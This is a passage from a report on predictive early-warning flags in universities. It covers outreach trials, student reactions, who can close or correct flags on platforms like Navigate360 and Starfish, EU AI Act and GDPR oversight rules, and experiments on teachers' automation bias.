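Smaller trials have tested parts of this process separately. *How Can Predictive Learning Analytics and Motivational Interventions Increase Student Retention* (Herodotou, Naydenova and colleagues, 2020) studied 630 Open University students whom a model had given a low chance of completing their studies. Support staff sent motivational messages by text, phone and email to 318 of them, chosen at random. These students were significantly more likely to stay than the 312 in the control group.

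In the Nottingham Trent and Sheffield Hallam trials, both groups of students received some contact, so neither trial compared contact with no contact. Nottingham Trent rates students' engagement each day on a scale from 1 to 5. In the ten days after an alert, the rating averaged 1.77 for students in the call group and 1.78 for those who got the email. After adjusting for differences between the students, the researchers estimated that the calls raised the rating by 0.02, with a range of uncertainty from about −0.04 to 0.08.

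That estimate is an average across the whole call group, most of whom never answered the phone, so the calls could have helped those who did answer by more than the average suggests. But even if the true average were 0.08 and the whole gain came from the students who answered, they would have gained only about 0.2 points each.

The Sheffield Hallam trial, which covered 514 flagged students, compared an email alone with an email, a text message and a call. It also found no significant benefit from the extra contact. Students still welcomed the calls, and TASO reports that some felt "the university cared". A college may keep calling for that reason, but the calls probably won't increase engagement by much.

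These results are compatible with the Open University's, because contacting a student may help even if a call adds little to an email. TASO recommends comparing an email with no contact, which would test this directly. A message from the university may also matter more to Open University students, who study at a distance, than to students who see their teachers every week.

In a Dutch experiment described in *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education*, Plak and colleagues gave a large university's student counsellors information about individual students' risk. The system identified at-risk students accurately, but counselling that used it neither reduced first-year dropout nor improved grades. The researchers suggest that counsellors may also need guidance on how to help the students. If so, making the flags more accurate, through a better model or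 instructors' corrections, will not help much until the college improves the support that follows a flag.

### Evidence from matched students and thresholds

*Stabilising Learner Trajectories* evaluated outreach at Massey University in New Zealand, where software makes a daily estimate of each student's chance of completing a qualification. Between 2022 and 2024, support staff contacted 1,859 at-risk students by email, phone or text. The researchers matched these students with similar students on the same programme whom staff had not contacted, instead of assigning outreach at random.

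Students who stop studying without telling the university make this kind of comparison difficult. They are still registered but may have been gone for weeks, so including them would make the uncontacted group look worse. To address this, the researchers gave most weight in the matching to each student's risk score from the month before the outreach. When a student disappears, their clicks stop and their estimated chance of completing falls, so the method is unlikely to match them with a student who is still active.

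*Stabilising Learner Trajectories* reports that the supported students failed 0.78 fewer courses in the year of the outreach, with a margin of error from 0.17 to 1.34. They also passed more courses and made more progress towards their qualifications, but those differences could have been due to chance.

Another of the paper's results casts doubt on the comparison. By the end of the same year, the supported students had failed 3.6 fewer courses than their matches over their whole time at the university. About 2.8 of those seem to date from earlier years, and most students received support in only one year, so the outreach cannot account for most of the gap. This suggests that the supported students already had better records than their matches, and that some of the improvement in the year of the outreach may have happened without it.

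Perdomo and colleagues used a different method to study risk scores in Wisconsin's public schools, rather than universities. They compared students whose scores fell just on either side of a threshold. Students with almost the same score should face similar difficulties, so a difference in their later results can be attributed to the flag and whatever the school did about it. According to Schechtman and colleagues, the effects were small. The researchers lacked data on what the schools did next, so they could not tell whether the help was ineffective or students never received it.

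Colleges could use the same method without denying help to anyone who would normally get it. The results would apply only to students near the threshold, but those are the students for whom equally accurate models often give conflicting predictions.

### How flagged students react

Most of these studies measure grades or retention and include little about how students feel when they are flagged. *Awareness to Action* (2025) surveyed 356 students at Arizona State University, mostly in their first year, about the university's Academic Status Reports. Instructors write these alerts themselves and can use them to praise a student or raise a concern. Of the students surveyed, 110 had received at least one alert.

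When they learned of their first report, 48 of the 110 students (44 per cent) felt bad, 25 felt indifferent and 13 felt good. These figures probably understate how upsetting a warning is, since 40 of the 110 had received only positive reports. If none of those 40 felt bad, the 48 who did would make up 69 per cent of the remaining 70. About two in five students worried about what the instructor now thought of them, and almost as many worried that their parents would find out.

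Even so, 64 per cent said they had changed something afterwards, most often their study habits, attendance or participation in class. On average, they felt supported by the instructor and disagreed that the report had pressured them to drop the course. Nineteen per cent did drop or withdraw, but there was no similar group of students without a report to compare them with, so it is unclear whether the reports made withdrawal more or less likely. The survey also relies on students' own accounts, and those who had already left the university could not take part.

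Students seem to prefer hearing from the instructor. In an earlier survey by Velasco, which *Awareness to Action* cites, 76 per cent of students said they wanted to talk to their instructor after an alert, but only 33 per cent wanted to talk to an adviser. If the flag goes only to an adviser, the instructor may not know to talk to the student. Velasco also found that the most common response to an alert was to do nothing.

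Students may react differently to an automated flag, because a message based on clicks may not show them that somebody has noticed them, as an instructor's report does. They may also find the message easier to dismiss, especially if they have been working offline and know it is mistaken.

### Whether alerts cause students to leave

Some research links alerts to dropout. On EdTech describes a City University of New York (CUNY) dissertation on community college students, in which flagged students did worse on every outcome, even after the author accounted for their backgrounds and progress in college. Flagged students who received no help had the highest risk of dropping out, while those who also received tutoring or a message of praise did better. The author concludes that a flag partly signals to students that college is not for them.

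The students' existing difficulties could produce the same pattern. Suppose two students have identical grades and attendance, but one has told her instructor that she lost her job. The instructor flags only her, and she later leaves. Adjusting for grades and attendance cannot remove this difference, because the college's records do not include the lost job. Similarly, flagged students who go to tutoring may have fewer problems outside college, or more time to attend, than those who don't.

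To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare students in similar difficulty, only some of whom receive an alert. The MAAPS students had more alerts and advising than the comparison group, and they graduated at the same rate. Among students whose parents had not graduated from college, 74 per cent of the MAAPS group had graduated or were still enrolled after six years, compared with 76 per cent of the comparison group. But graduation alone did not differ between these students, and a further test could not confirm that the programme affected them differently from the rest. The Dutch experiment and the Wisconsin study also do not suggest that flags cause large numbers of students to leave.

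However, these studies mostly tested flags that staff saw. At Georgia State, for instance, students could not see their own risk level. The studies therefore provide little evidence about what happens when software tells a student directly that she is at risk and nobody follows up, which is the dissertation's concern. Students' existing difficulties probably explain most of the link between flags and dropout, but the message itself may still discourage some students. A college could test this by randomly choosing which flagged students see the alert, while offering all of them the same help.

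### When colleges use the data against students

A college can also use predictions to remove students. In January 2016 the student newspaper at Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland reported that the president, Simon Newman, had planned to use a survey of new students to identify those likely to leave. He wanted 20 to 25 of them to go before the university counted its enrolment, so that their departure would not lower its retention rate. Some staff objected, and the university did not carry out the plan. It later dismissed two professors, including the newspaper's adviser, but offered to reinstate them after an outcry. Newman resigned at the end of February.

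The plan used a questionnaire rather than click data, but a risk score would have served the same purpose, and a student could then have lost her place because of a false alarm.

Critics of EAB's software have raised a less extreme possibility, that students are pressured to change majors. Rossman and colleagues looked for signs of this at Georgia State and found none. In spring 2020, 16 per cent of the Black students in the trial were majoring in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, the same share as among the other students. This was also true within the MAAPS group alone.

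Engagement records can affect a student's right to remain in a country. British universities must monitor whether the international students they sponsor for visas are taking part in their courses, and must stop sponsoring those who are not. They can use evidence such as attendance, submitted work and contact with staff. There seems to be no public count of students who have lost sponsorship mainly because of online activity data, so it is hard to know how often this has happened because of a mistaken record.

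The use of such data in disciplinary cases is better documented. In 2021 Dartmouth College's medical school accused 17 students of cheating after their Canvas activity logs appeared to show them opening course materials during online exams. The New York Times reported that devices left logged in to Canvas could generate that activity with nobody using them. The school later dropped all the charges, and its dean apologised to the students.

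## Who can change a flag

When a record is misleading, as the Canvas logs at Dartmouth were, somebody has to act on that knowledge before it harms the student. Take the student from the earlier example, whom the software flagged for two missing assignments after his instructor had agreed to accept them late. She could "override" the flag in five senses of the word:

- **Closing the flag** takes it off the list of open cases. The gradebook still shows two missing assignments, so the software may flag him again next week.
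- **Adding a note** tells the next reader about the extension. The flag stays open, and the outreach goes ahead unless that reader decides otherwise.
- **Stopping the outreach** spares him a mistaken email or call, but his name may stay red on the dashboard.
- **Correcting the data** means recording that the assignments are not yet due. The software can then recalculate his risk from accurate records.
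- **Changing the score or threshold** alters the result directly. Somebody could lower his score by hand or raise the threshold, though a higher threshold would also remove other students' flags.

Correcting the data is the best remedy for this student, because the gradebook is wrong. It would not help a student who studies offline, since the log accurately shows that she did not log in. Her instructor would need to close the flag or stop the outreach. A note alone helps neither student unless somebody reads it and acts.

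### What each system allows

Penn State is moving from Starfish to Navigate360, EAB's other alert platform. In Navigate360, an alert can open a case, an electronic file where staff from different offices record their work with the student. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *How to Create & Resolve a Case* explains that each institution chooses which alerts open cases, and that only staff with permission can view or manage those cases. Starfish has separate permissions for viewing and managing a flag. At Missouri S&T, an administrator sets these permissions for each type of flag, and people need the "manage" permission to comment on a flag or clear it.

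Canvas offers a list called Students in Need of Attention to institutions that have bought an add-on. Canvas' *How do I edit criteria at the course level* explains how to change the rules behind the list. The Open University's *Vice-Chancellor endorses the EAI Dashboard* (2022) lists tutors, student support teams and the staff who run each module among the dashboard's users.

The table shows who holds each power. "Unclear" means that the published guides do not settle the question.

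| Power | Navigate360 | Starfish | Canvas list | Open University dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the flag | Staff with permission to manage the case, including instructors at some universities | Roles with permission to manage that type of flag | Unclear; the list updates as students meet or stop meeting the criteria | Unclear |
| Add a note | Staff managing the case; at one university, instructors can edit their own alerts | Roles with permission to manage that type of flag | Unclear | Unclear |
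| Stop the outreach | Unclear; an email may go out when the case opens | Unclear; an email may go out when the flag appears | The instructor, for messages she sends herself | The tutor, for her own messages; unclear for the support team's |
| Correct the data | An administrator, for a submitted progress report at one college | Unclear | The instructor, for marks; unclear for activity logs | Unclear |
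| Change the score or threshold | The institution, for which alerts open cases; unclear for the model | An administrator, for the flag's rules | The instructor or an administrator, for the whole course | Unclear |

Colleges that use the same type of software can give instructors different powers. Stockton University, which uses Navigate360, tells teaching staff to use their professional judgement to decide whether a student has made enough progress for them to close a case. At Nazareth University, which uses Starfish, who can clear a flag depends on the type of flag and their relationship with the student. Nazareth also lets advisers add a comment without clearing the flag.

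Crafton Hills College's *Flag Triage Action Guide for Gen. Pop. Students*, another guide to Starfish, tells staff never to clear an automatic flag for inactivity on Canvas. The system removes the flag when the student logs in. A student who has downloaded her materials therefore keeps the flag until she logs in, even if staff know she is working. Logging in for ten seconds removes it, even if she does nothing while logged in.

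The college also has a "3-Flags" alert, which shows that a student's flags form a pattern. Staff can leave the inactivity flag unchanged so that it counts towards this pattern. This makes some sense because several small problems may matter more than any one of them, but a misleading inactivity flag can then help trigger a second alert.

### What closing a flag records

A college could learn a lot from its staff's disagreements with the software, but the forms for closing flags make these disagreements difficult to record. East Tennessee State University's *Navigate360* (2026) gives staff four outcomes for closing a case: the student did not reply, the student reported that the issue was already resolved, the student received support, or the closure was administrative. None of these means that the alert was mistaken. Someone closing the flag of the student with the extension would probably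 choose "already resolved", although he never had the problem.

Ramapo College's *How to Close To Do Items for Staff* (2023), for Starfish, also lists no reason for closing a flag that says the flag was wrong. Its four reasons are that the student will take action, the student has not responded, the student will contact the professor, or the instructor considers the flag resolved. Staff can explain a mistake in a comment, but a college would have to read every comment to count its false alarms.

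Closing a flag does not show that the student is doing better. Augustana College's *What to do when a flag is assigned to you* (2023) tells advisers that a cleared flag means someone has acted on it, and that the issue may remain. At Minnesota State University, Mankato, staff can close a case if the student doesn't reply within two or three business days. The university's *Navigate360 Case Closure Reasons and Definitions* advises instructors who are still concerned to submit another alert or contact the student-success office. An instructor may therefore need to challenge the closing of a flag as well as the flag itself.

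An instructor who raises a flag may not learn why somebody closed it. At Ramapo, if the person clearing the flag leaves the comment box empty, the instructor gets a standard email without details. Eastern Washington University's *Early Warning System (EWS)* tells staff that they will get an email when the outreach is complete, but that some emails leave out details to protect the student's privacy. Advisers may have spent two weeks texting and phoning the student before that email arrives.

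An instructor may find a mistaken flag easier to fix if she issued it herself. Bemidji State University's *Navigate How-To Guide for Faculty* (2025) shows instructors how to edit an alert they have issued and see which staff are handling the case. At Centre College, however, instructors cannot edit a progress report after submitting it and have to email the system's administrators about errors (*Navigate360 FAQs*).

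An instructor may also close a flag too late to stop the first message. Radford University's *Clearing Flags in Starfish* explains that students get an automatic email when an academic flag appears. At Buffalo State, opening a Navigate360 case sends emails to the student and the student's adviser. According to a guide to SEAtS, another student-success platform, closing a case there stops any further steps in the outreach, but staff need a separate permission to do it.

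### Changing the rule or the score

Canvas gives instructors the most direct control over what counts as a problem. According to Northwestern Michigan College's *Canvas Corner Volume 13 (Season 2)*, instructors can set limits for the last page view, the last participation, discussion posts, the course score, late work and missing work. Students appear on the list only if they meet all the active criteria, so adding a criterion shortens the list.

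If the only criterion is missing work, for example, the student with the extension will appear. Adding a course score below 60 per cent as a second criterion will remove him, because his average is at least 66 per cent. But it will also remove every other student with missing work and a score of 60 or more, including some who need a reminder. Changing the criteria for the whole course is a clumsy way to correct one flag, and it won't change a risk score that an adviser sees on a separate platform.

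The administrator of a Starfish system can change its flag rules too, and Sierra College's *Sierra Connect (Starfish)* lets any employee request a change. New flags there need approval from a dean or director. This process suits a rule that keeps producing bad flags, but it would be too slow to correct one student's flag this week.

A model's score is harder to change than a rule. When the University of Montana introduced a predictive model in Navigate in spring 2022, advisers could fill in a form if they thought a student's predicted level of support was wrong. According to the university's *Feedback for predictive modeling and success markers*, each form was to cover one student, and the university planned to review the forms at the end of the semester and make adjustments for the autumn. The forms could have improved the model for later students, but a student with a mistaken score in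 February would have finished the term before anyone reviewed the adviser's form.

Instructors can object to a score more precisely when they can see the reasons for it. Cal State LA's *Predictive Influencers* (2022) shows staff which facts, such as the share of attempted credits a student has earned, raised or lowered the student's predicted level. But the displayed reasons may be incomplete. Watermark's *Updated Predict Success & Risk Factor Reasons (Spring 2023)* (2023) explains how administrators can reword or switch off the reasons that its student-success software displays, so an instructor could dispute every reason she sees and still miss the one that mattered.

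The Open University says its dashboard combines the weekly prediction with a second one, of whether the student will pass the module. A tutor who knows that an essay is nearly finished has good evidence against the weekly prediction, but much less against a prediction that the student will fail. In an earlier evaluation, the university found that training had not explained to tutors and module teams how the weekly model worked, and that many were reluctant to act on its results.

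### An objection at an Ontario college

McConvey and Guha's *This is not a data problem* (2024) gives the fullest account of how these powers work inside one institution. They studied Centennial College in Ontario, Canada, for four months in 2023, interviewing 33 people and reviewing the college's documents and systems. McConvey and colleagues later drew on this fieldwork for the simulated fairness corrections they tested.

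The college introduced its Early Alert System in the 2022–23 academic year. A data scientist built the models with DataRobot, which automates most of the work. The data scientist loaded the records and chose the outcome to predict, and the software filled in missing values, trained several models and recommended one. Success Advisors, each responsible for a group of students, saw every student marked red, yellow or green. They were not shown the probability behind the colour or the reasons for it, so the advising team had to build its own dashboard to look for reasons.

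Instructors had no part in designing the system. "For building the model is only me," the data scientist told the researchers. The researchers also asked a professor who had worked full-time at the college since 2014 which data-driven systems it used. The professor replied, "I'd have to guess." Students did not know that the college was sorting them by colour.

Before a professor at Centennial could dispute a red mark on a student who is doing well, she would have to find out that the system exists, perhaps because the student mentions a call from an adviser. The adviser could listen to her and decide not to call again, which would stop part of the outreach. But the adviser has no probability to examine and may not know which facts produced the colour.

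The adviser could take the objection to the director responsible for the system. A director told the researchers that the advising side owned the project and the data team owned the mathematics. "If there's something wrong with the algorithm, we can't do anything without them," the director said. The objection would then have to go to the data scientist, who could choose different features and rebuild the model but could not adjust its workings by hand. A new model would change other students' scores too. The college updated the scores once a semester, so even a successful objection might not change the colour until the next update.

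The professor might also have no error to report. For new students, the most predictive combination was age, programme and the season in which they applied, and all three could be correct for a student whose red mark was a false alarm. The combination surprised the advising team, who could not explain it. They had long used their own informal signs to identify students who needed help, but the director thought ten years of data were "hard to argue with".

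The college did not publish the model's accuracy. The data scientist would say only that it was "more than half", and that a model below 60 per cent would be unusable. Nobody had a clear duty to check for bias. A director trusted the data team to do it, while the data team relied on the automatic checks in DataRobot.

McConvey and Guha argue that the system automates part of the relationship between instructors and students. They have weaker evidence for this than for their account of who held which power. They interviewed only three professors and one adviser, the system was new, and they did not measure whether instructors had stopped approaching struggling students themselves. The first author also worked at the college, which probably made it easier to see how the offices dealt with one another but could have affected what colleagues chose to say. Still, people on both sides of the system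 independently described the same gap, in which advisers used scores they could not change and the data scientist produced scores without knowing the students.

### What a vendor controls

Centennial ran its modelling software on its own records, so it could choose the outcome, the features and what red meant. It defined "at risk" as the quarter of students with the lowest predicted chance of graduating, and could have changed that definition without DataRobot's help. Much of the professor's difficulty therefore came from how the college had divided responsibility among its offices. A member of the advising team made the same point, and the paper's title comes from their words.

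The software limited what the data scientist could see and change. Suppose a student's high school average was 91 per cent, but the official record is blank and the software fills in a typical value of 74. No one typed a wrong number, so to correct the score, somebody would have to notice the blank, find the real average and run the model again.

A college that buys a finished platform usually controls less. McConvey and colleagues explain that the vendor typically chooses the features, the outcome, the training records and the measure that the model optimises. Contracts generally prevent the college from inspecting or altering the model. The college can still change the data it sends, set thresholds on the scores it gets back and decide what its staff do next. McConvey and colleagues also point out that the college does not know why a student scored 72 per cent, while the vendor does not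 know that an instructor moved a deadline.

Vendors expect staff to disagree with some scores. Watermark's *Why is this student at this risk level* explains that the company's models can use only the data a college provides. It advises staff who have strong information contradicting a student's risk level to use what they know to improve on the result. This is sensible advice, but it leaves the risk level unchanged. Civitas Learning warns advisers that when a strong student has a low predicted chance of staying, a change in behaviour may have revealed a family, financial or health crisis. An instructor who disagrees with a score may have information the model lacks, or the score may reflect something she hasn't heard about yet. A short conversation with the student would often show which is true.

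The vendor may also fix how many students get a warning. Watermark's *This student has a high percentage for their risk level* explains that the software always marks 10 per cent of students as high risk, 30 per cent as medium and 60 per cent as low. If 900 of 1,000 students are going to complete their courses, the software will still mark 400 as high or medium risk. At least 300 of those 400 will complete, even if the software finds all 100 who will not. If a correction moves one student out of the high-risk group, another has to replace them, so corrections cannot make the group smaller.

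A college could ask for more control in its contract, such as the right to audit the model or test it for bias before use. McConvey and colleagues doubt that this often works. Colleges may lack the expertise to write the terms, vendors can withhold details as trade secrets, and there are too few suppliers for one college to have much influence. Colleges also get some AI features through existing subscriptions or cheap purchases that bypass the usual review.

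Colleges can sometimes overcome these obstacles, as Texas A&M's request for models without race suggests. A college may already control the permissions for closing a flag or stopping an email. It does not need access to the vendor's model to give instructors those permissions, so a contract is not a good reason to withhold them.

### Messages sent before anyone can object

Some vendors now advertise products that act on a flag without waiting for staff. In July 2026, The EDU Ledger reported that EAB was marketing a Navigate360 AI Assistant that detects students' difficulties and "launches the right next step autonomously". Newer competitors, including ibl.ai's MentorAI and SEAtS ONE, are marketed with agents that message students directly at any hour and refer them to tutoring, financial aid or mental health support.

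The delay before an adviser reviews a flag gives other people time to object. Suppose a gradebook import on Sunday night wrongly shows that 30 students missed an assignment. If the advisers review their flags on Monday afternoon, the instructor can notice the error that morning and warn the advisers. If the software messages students immediately, all 30 will have the message before the instructor wakes up. She can still correct the gradebook and apologise, but she cannot prevent the worry or stop a student from dropping the course because of it.

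Automatic messages are much older than these assistants. Wilkes Community College's *Watermark Engagement Faculty/Staff Resources* describes alerts that go to students as well as to their advisers and faculty mentors. The college sends grade alerts three times a semester to students with marks below 70. These messages follow fixed rules, so an instructor can predict what will trigger one and when. An assistant that chooses the next step itself is harder to predict. Wilkes also usefully delays its alert for a low overall average until the average has stayed at 2.0 or below for at least three days.

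It is unclear whether the Navigate360 assistant is as autonomous in practice as its marketing suggests. The administrators quoted in The EDU Ledger mostly describe help with writing. One said it made her team's emails more direct, and another praised its templates for messages about absences and emergencies. If a person still reads and sends those emails, the assistant saves time and still leaves that person a chance to object. A college choosing such a product should find out which actions need a person's approval and whether the vendor can add actions later without asking the college.

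Georgia State follows the opposite rule and has an adviser decide how to respond to each alert. "AI never responds to alerts," Renick told The EDU Ledger. People also write and check every answer the university's chatbot gives, and the chatbot forwards any student message that mentions mental health to a member of the dean of students' office.

This rule may require less staff time than expected. If advisers spent five minutes deciding what to do about each of 100,000 alerts a year, the decisions would take about 8,300 hours, or the time of four or five full-time staff. The calls and meetings that follow would take far longer. Five minutes is only a guess, and an adviser with a long list might approve a message without much thought. The rule also gives the decision to an adviser, so an instructor still needs a way to reach the adviser before the student receives the message.

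### Whether the EU's AI Act covers engagement flags

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, and its education section has four entries. They cover systems intended for:

- deciding admissions or assigning people to institutions;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning;
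- assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to access;
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

None of the entries mentions dropout or engagement. The strongest argument for including engagement flags relies on the second entry. A model that uses students' marks to decide who should have tutoring arguably evaluates learning outcomes and steers the students' learning. The counter-argument is that predicting whether someone will leave is different from evaluating what she has learned. The Open University's weekly prediction fits the entry poorly, because a student can submit an assignment without having learned much.

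The third entry could apply if a college used risk scores to keep students out of demanding programmes. The classification depends on the vendor's intended purpose, but a college that changes this purpose can take on the vendor's duties. This might happen if a college bought a tool for offering tutoring and then used it to exclude students from engineering. Courts do not yet seem to have decided how the education entries apply to engagement flags.

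The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work for an assessment made by a person. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which includes using personal data to predict someone's behaviour or performance. If an individual risk score falls within one of the education entries, the vendor cannot avoid the duties on the grounds that an adviser makes the final decision.

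The Act may not cover software that applies a simple rule. The Act's definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and its introduction excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Software that flags students after seven days without a login would probably not count as AI, even if it was wrong about more students than a model was.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) and interpret its results correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and stop it.

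Of the five powers, closing a flag and stopping the outreach have the clearest support in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The article does not expressly require that the same people be able to correct a student's data or move the threshold, and it does not give these powers to every instructor. Under Article 26, the institution using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A college could assign it to advisers and leave instructors with no more power than before.

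If the software sent emails autonomously, an adviser might learn of one only after it was sent. She could still close the flag, but it is debatable whether she could override the output in any useful sense. That might depend on whether the output is the risk score or the message.

Colleges do not have to meet these duties yet. The Act originally applied them to Annex III systems from August 2026. An amending law, which entered into force in July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Transitional rules may give some systems already in use by then more time.

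### The ban on inferring emotions

Another part of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in education and at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An engagement flag might seem to be covered, since "disengaged" often means bored or uninterested.

The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and ways of moving or typing. The ban therefore appears not to cover a flag based on logins and missing assignments, but it would probably cover software that used a webcam to judge whether students were interested in a lecture. The guidelines do not bind courts, which could read the ban more broadly.

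A college might detect AI agents with a plug-in that records typing patterns to check whether a person is at the keyboard. Such a plug-in does not infer emotions, but the ban would probably apply if the college used the same recordings to identify frustrated or bored students.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and it covers software that follows fixed rules as well as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

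The SCHUFA judgment weakens an argument a college might make, that Article 22 never applies to its flags because an adviser always decides what to do. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA for information about her data. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

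The EU's Court of Justice rejected this defence in December 2023. It held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the person could be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency denied making the decision. Centennial has a similar split between owning the project and owning the mathematics, although the GDPR does not generally apply to a Canadian college.

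The judgment might cover a college whose staff nearly always follow the score. However, SCHUFA was an independent company, while an early-warning vendor usually processes data on the college's behalf, so the college would probably be responsible for both the score and the decision.

A student would also have to show that the decision affected her significantly. An email offering free tutoring almost certainly would not meet that test, but losing a place on a course probably would. European data protection authorities give university admissions as an example of a significant decision. Students who miss out on scarce support because the software rated them as safe fall between these cases. Missing out could affect whether they graduate, but it is unsettled whether failing to offer help counts as a decision under Article 22.

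The GDPR also lets students have inaccurate personal data corrected, which would help if the gradebook were wrong. They can object to profiling that the college justifies by its public task or its legitimate interests, and the college must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Objecting is more useful than correction to a student who studies offline, since her log is accurate. All of these rights belong to the student, so her instructor can tell her about them but cannot use them for her.

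British universities, including the Open University, follow the UK's version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed that law's limits on automated decisions but kept the right to human intervention and the right to contest a significant decision. The SCHUFA judgment came after Britain left the EU and does not bind British courts.

### Correcting records in the United States

Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974, an American student can ask her college to amend an education record that is inaccurate, misleading or a violation of her privacy. If the college refuses, she can have a hearing. If she loses, she can add a statement to the record explaining why she disagrees, and the college must include it whenever it discloses the disputed part. Of the five powers, FERPA gives her a chance to correct the data and, if that fails, a right to add a note.

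A risk score that the college or its vendor stores under a student's name is probably an education record, because the law covers records that relate directly to a student and are maintained by the college or someone acting for it. It is much less clear that the student could have the score changed. The US Department of Education and the courts have read the right to amend a record as a way to correct recording mistakes. A student can use it if the college entered a B as a D, but not to argue that her essay deserved a B.

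By the same reasoning, she has a strong case if the record shows an assignment as missing when she submitted it. A 72 per cent risk of leaving is harder to challenge, since it can be correctly calculated even if she stays. She might argue that the score is misleading because it ignores her offline study, but the college could reply that the score is a judgement based on accurate records. There seems to be no leading court decision on this point.

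Enforcement is also weak. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* that students cannot sue a university for breaching FERPA's limits on disclosure, and courts have generally treated the law's other provisions the same way. A student can complain to the Department of Education, but is unlikely to get a result before the outreach begins. An instructor can usually correct an ordinary gradebook error within minutes, if either the instructor or the student knows about the flag.

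## Why instructors follow or ignore flags

An instructor who has permission to close a mistaken flag may still leave it open. One reason is automation bias, in which she accepts the flag without checking it properly because software produced it. The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people see a system make mistakes and then distrust it even when it could help them.

Following a flag and ignoring it can have the same result for the student, because outreach from the software or an adviser goes ahead unless somebody overrides the flag. If instructors send the messages themselves, ignoring a flag may instead mean that a student who needs help hears from nobody.

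Both following and ignoring a flag can be reasonable. An instructor with 300 students has good reason to take a flag seriously if she knows nothing else about the student. A tutor who has just read the student's draft can reasonably give the flag little weight. Instructors make a mistake when they give a flag much more or much less weight than its accuracy justifies.

### How much weight a recommendation gets

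*This Student Needs to Stay Back* (Mai, Köchling and Wehner, 2022) measured how much a learning platform's recommendation influenced 372 instructors in Germany. The paper uses "instructor" for both school teachers and university lecturers, but its scenario was a school class at the end of the year. In each of 16 rounds, the instructor saw the profiles of two fictional pupils and chose the better performer. The platform's recommendation was either "Promotion is recommended" or "Promotion is endangered", where promotion means moving up to the next school year.

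The researchers used the choices to calculate how many points each detail added to or subtracted from a pupil's appeal. The wider the range, the more that type of information influenced the choices.

| Information in the profile | Share of influence | Least favoured version | Most favoured version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online exams taken | 33% | 3 of 18 (−76) | 17 of 18 (+75) |
| Platform's recommendation | 26% | Endangered (−58) | Recommended (+58) |
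| Activity on the platform | 21% | Never active (−43) | Always active (+44) |
| Parental support | 12% | High (−22) | Little (+19) |
| Name and picture | 8% | Maximilian (−5) | Layla (+6) |

Suppose a pupil studies offline. She has taken 17 of the exams, but the platform shows no other activity and marks her promotion as endangered, so her points total −26. A classmate who has taken only three exams, but is always active and has a positive recommendation, totals +26. These totals suggest that if the two were otherwise alike, the average instructor would rate the classmate higher.

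The shares depend on the values the researchers chose. If the number of exams had ranged only from 8 to 10, exams would have mattered less and the recommendation would have had a larger share. The recommendation also influenced some instructors much more than others. The profiles contained no marks or classwork, so the instructors had little other information to use.

Mai and colleagues call it surprising that the recommendation influenced participants, who they say did not know how the platform had produced it. But the instructions, printed in an earlier conference version of the paper, listed reading activity, meeting deadlines, forum participation and written submissions as indicators of risk. Most of these appeared nowhere else in the profiles. Participants therefore had some reason to treat the recommendation as extra evidence, so their reliance on it looks less like blind trust.

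In a follow-up experiment, 95 instructors first graded four fictional pupils using their own notes and the year's marks. They then saw a report from the learning management system and graded the same pupils again. The report showed time online and completed tests for all four, marked one pupil as at risk, and gave another a good prognosis.

The grades ran from 1 (best) to 16, with three steps to each full German grade. The at-risk pupil's average worsened from 8.78 to 9.12, about a ninth of a full grade. But the average for a pupil with no warning worsened almost as much, from 5.35 to 5.64, so the averages do not show that the warning was responsible.

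Differences between instructors provide slightly better evidence. Those who rated the recommendation as more important to them also lowered the at-risk pupil's grade more, by about 0.13 steps for each extra point on a seven-point scale. The good prognosis had no comparable effect. Instructors were about as confident in their grades after reading the report as before.

No instructor graded the students twice without seeing the report, so some of the changes may have come from grading a second time. Still, the warning seems to have had only a modest effect once instructors had a year's marks in front of them. Even a small effect would be a problem in practice, because a flag meant to help a student should not lower her grade for work she has already done.

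### Harsh mistakes with an AI label

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers correct a mistake less often if they think AI made it. The experiment was about grading schoolwork, not engagement flags. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw one piece of work in their own subject with a suggested score of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to either a colleague or an AI system.

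The score was always 5, which was wrong for the work each teacher saw. Some saw work with four correct answers out of five, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with only one correct answer, which deserved a 2. The teachers had a checklist showing which answers were right. They then entered the score they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair score.

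| Suggested score | Average distance from the fair score, colleague's label | Average distance from the fair score, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When a score was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if it had the AI label. The error that remained was 22 per cent larger, according to the widely reported figure. That figure is based on an estimated difference of 0.30 points, with a margin of error from 0.10 to 0.50, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. Without that adjustment, the difference between the averages is 0.20 points, or about 14 per cent.

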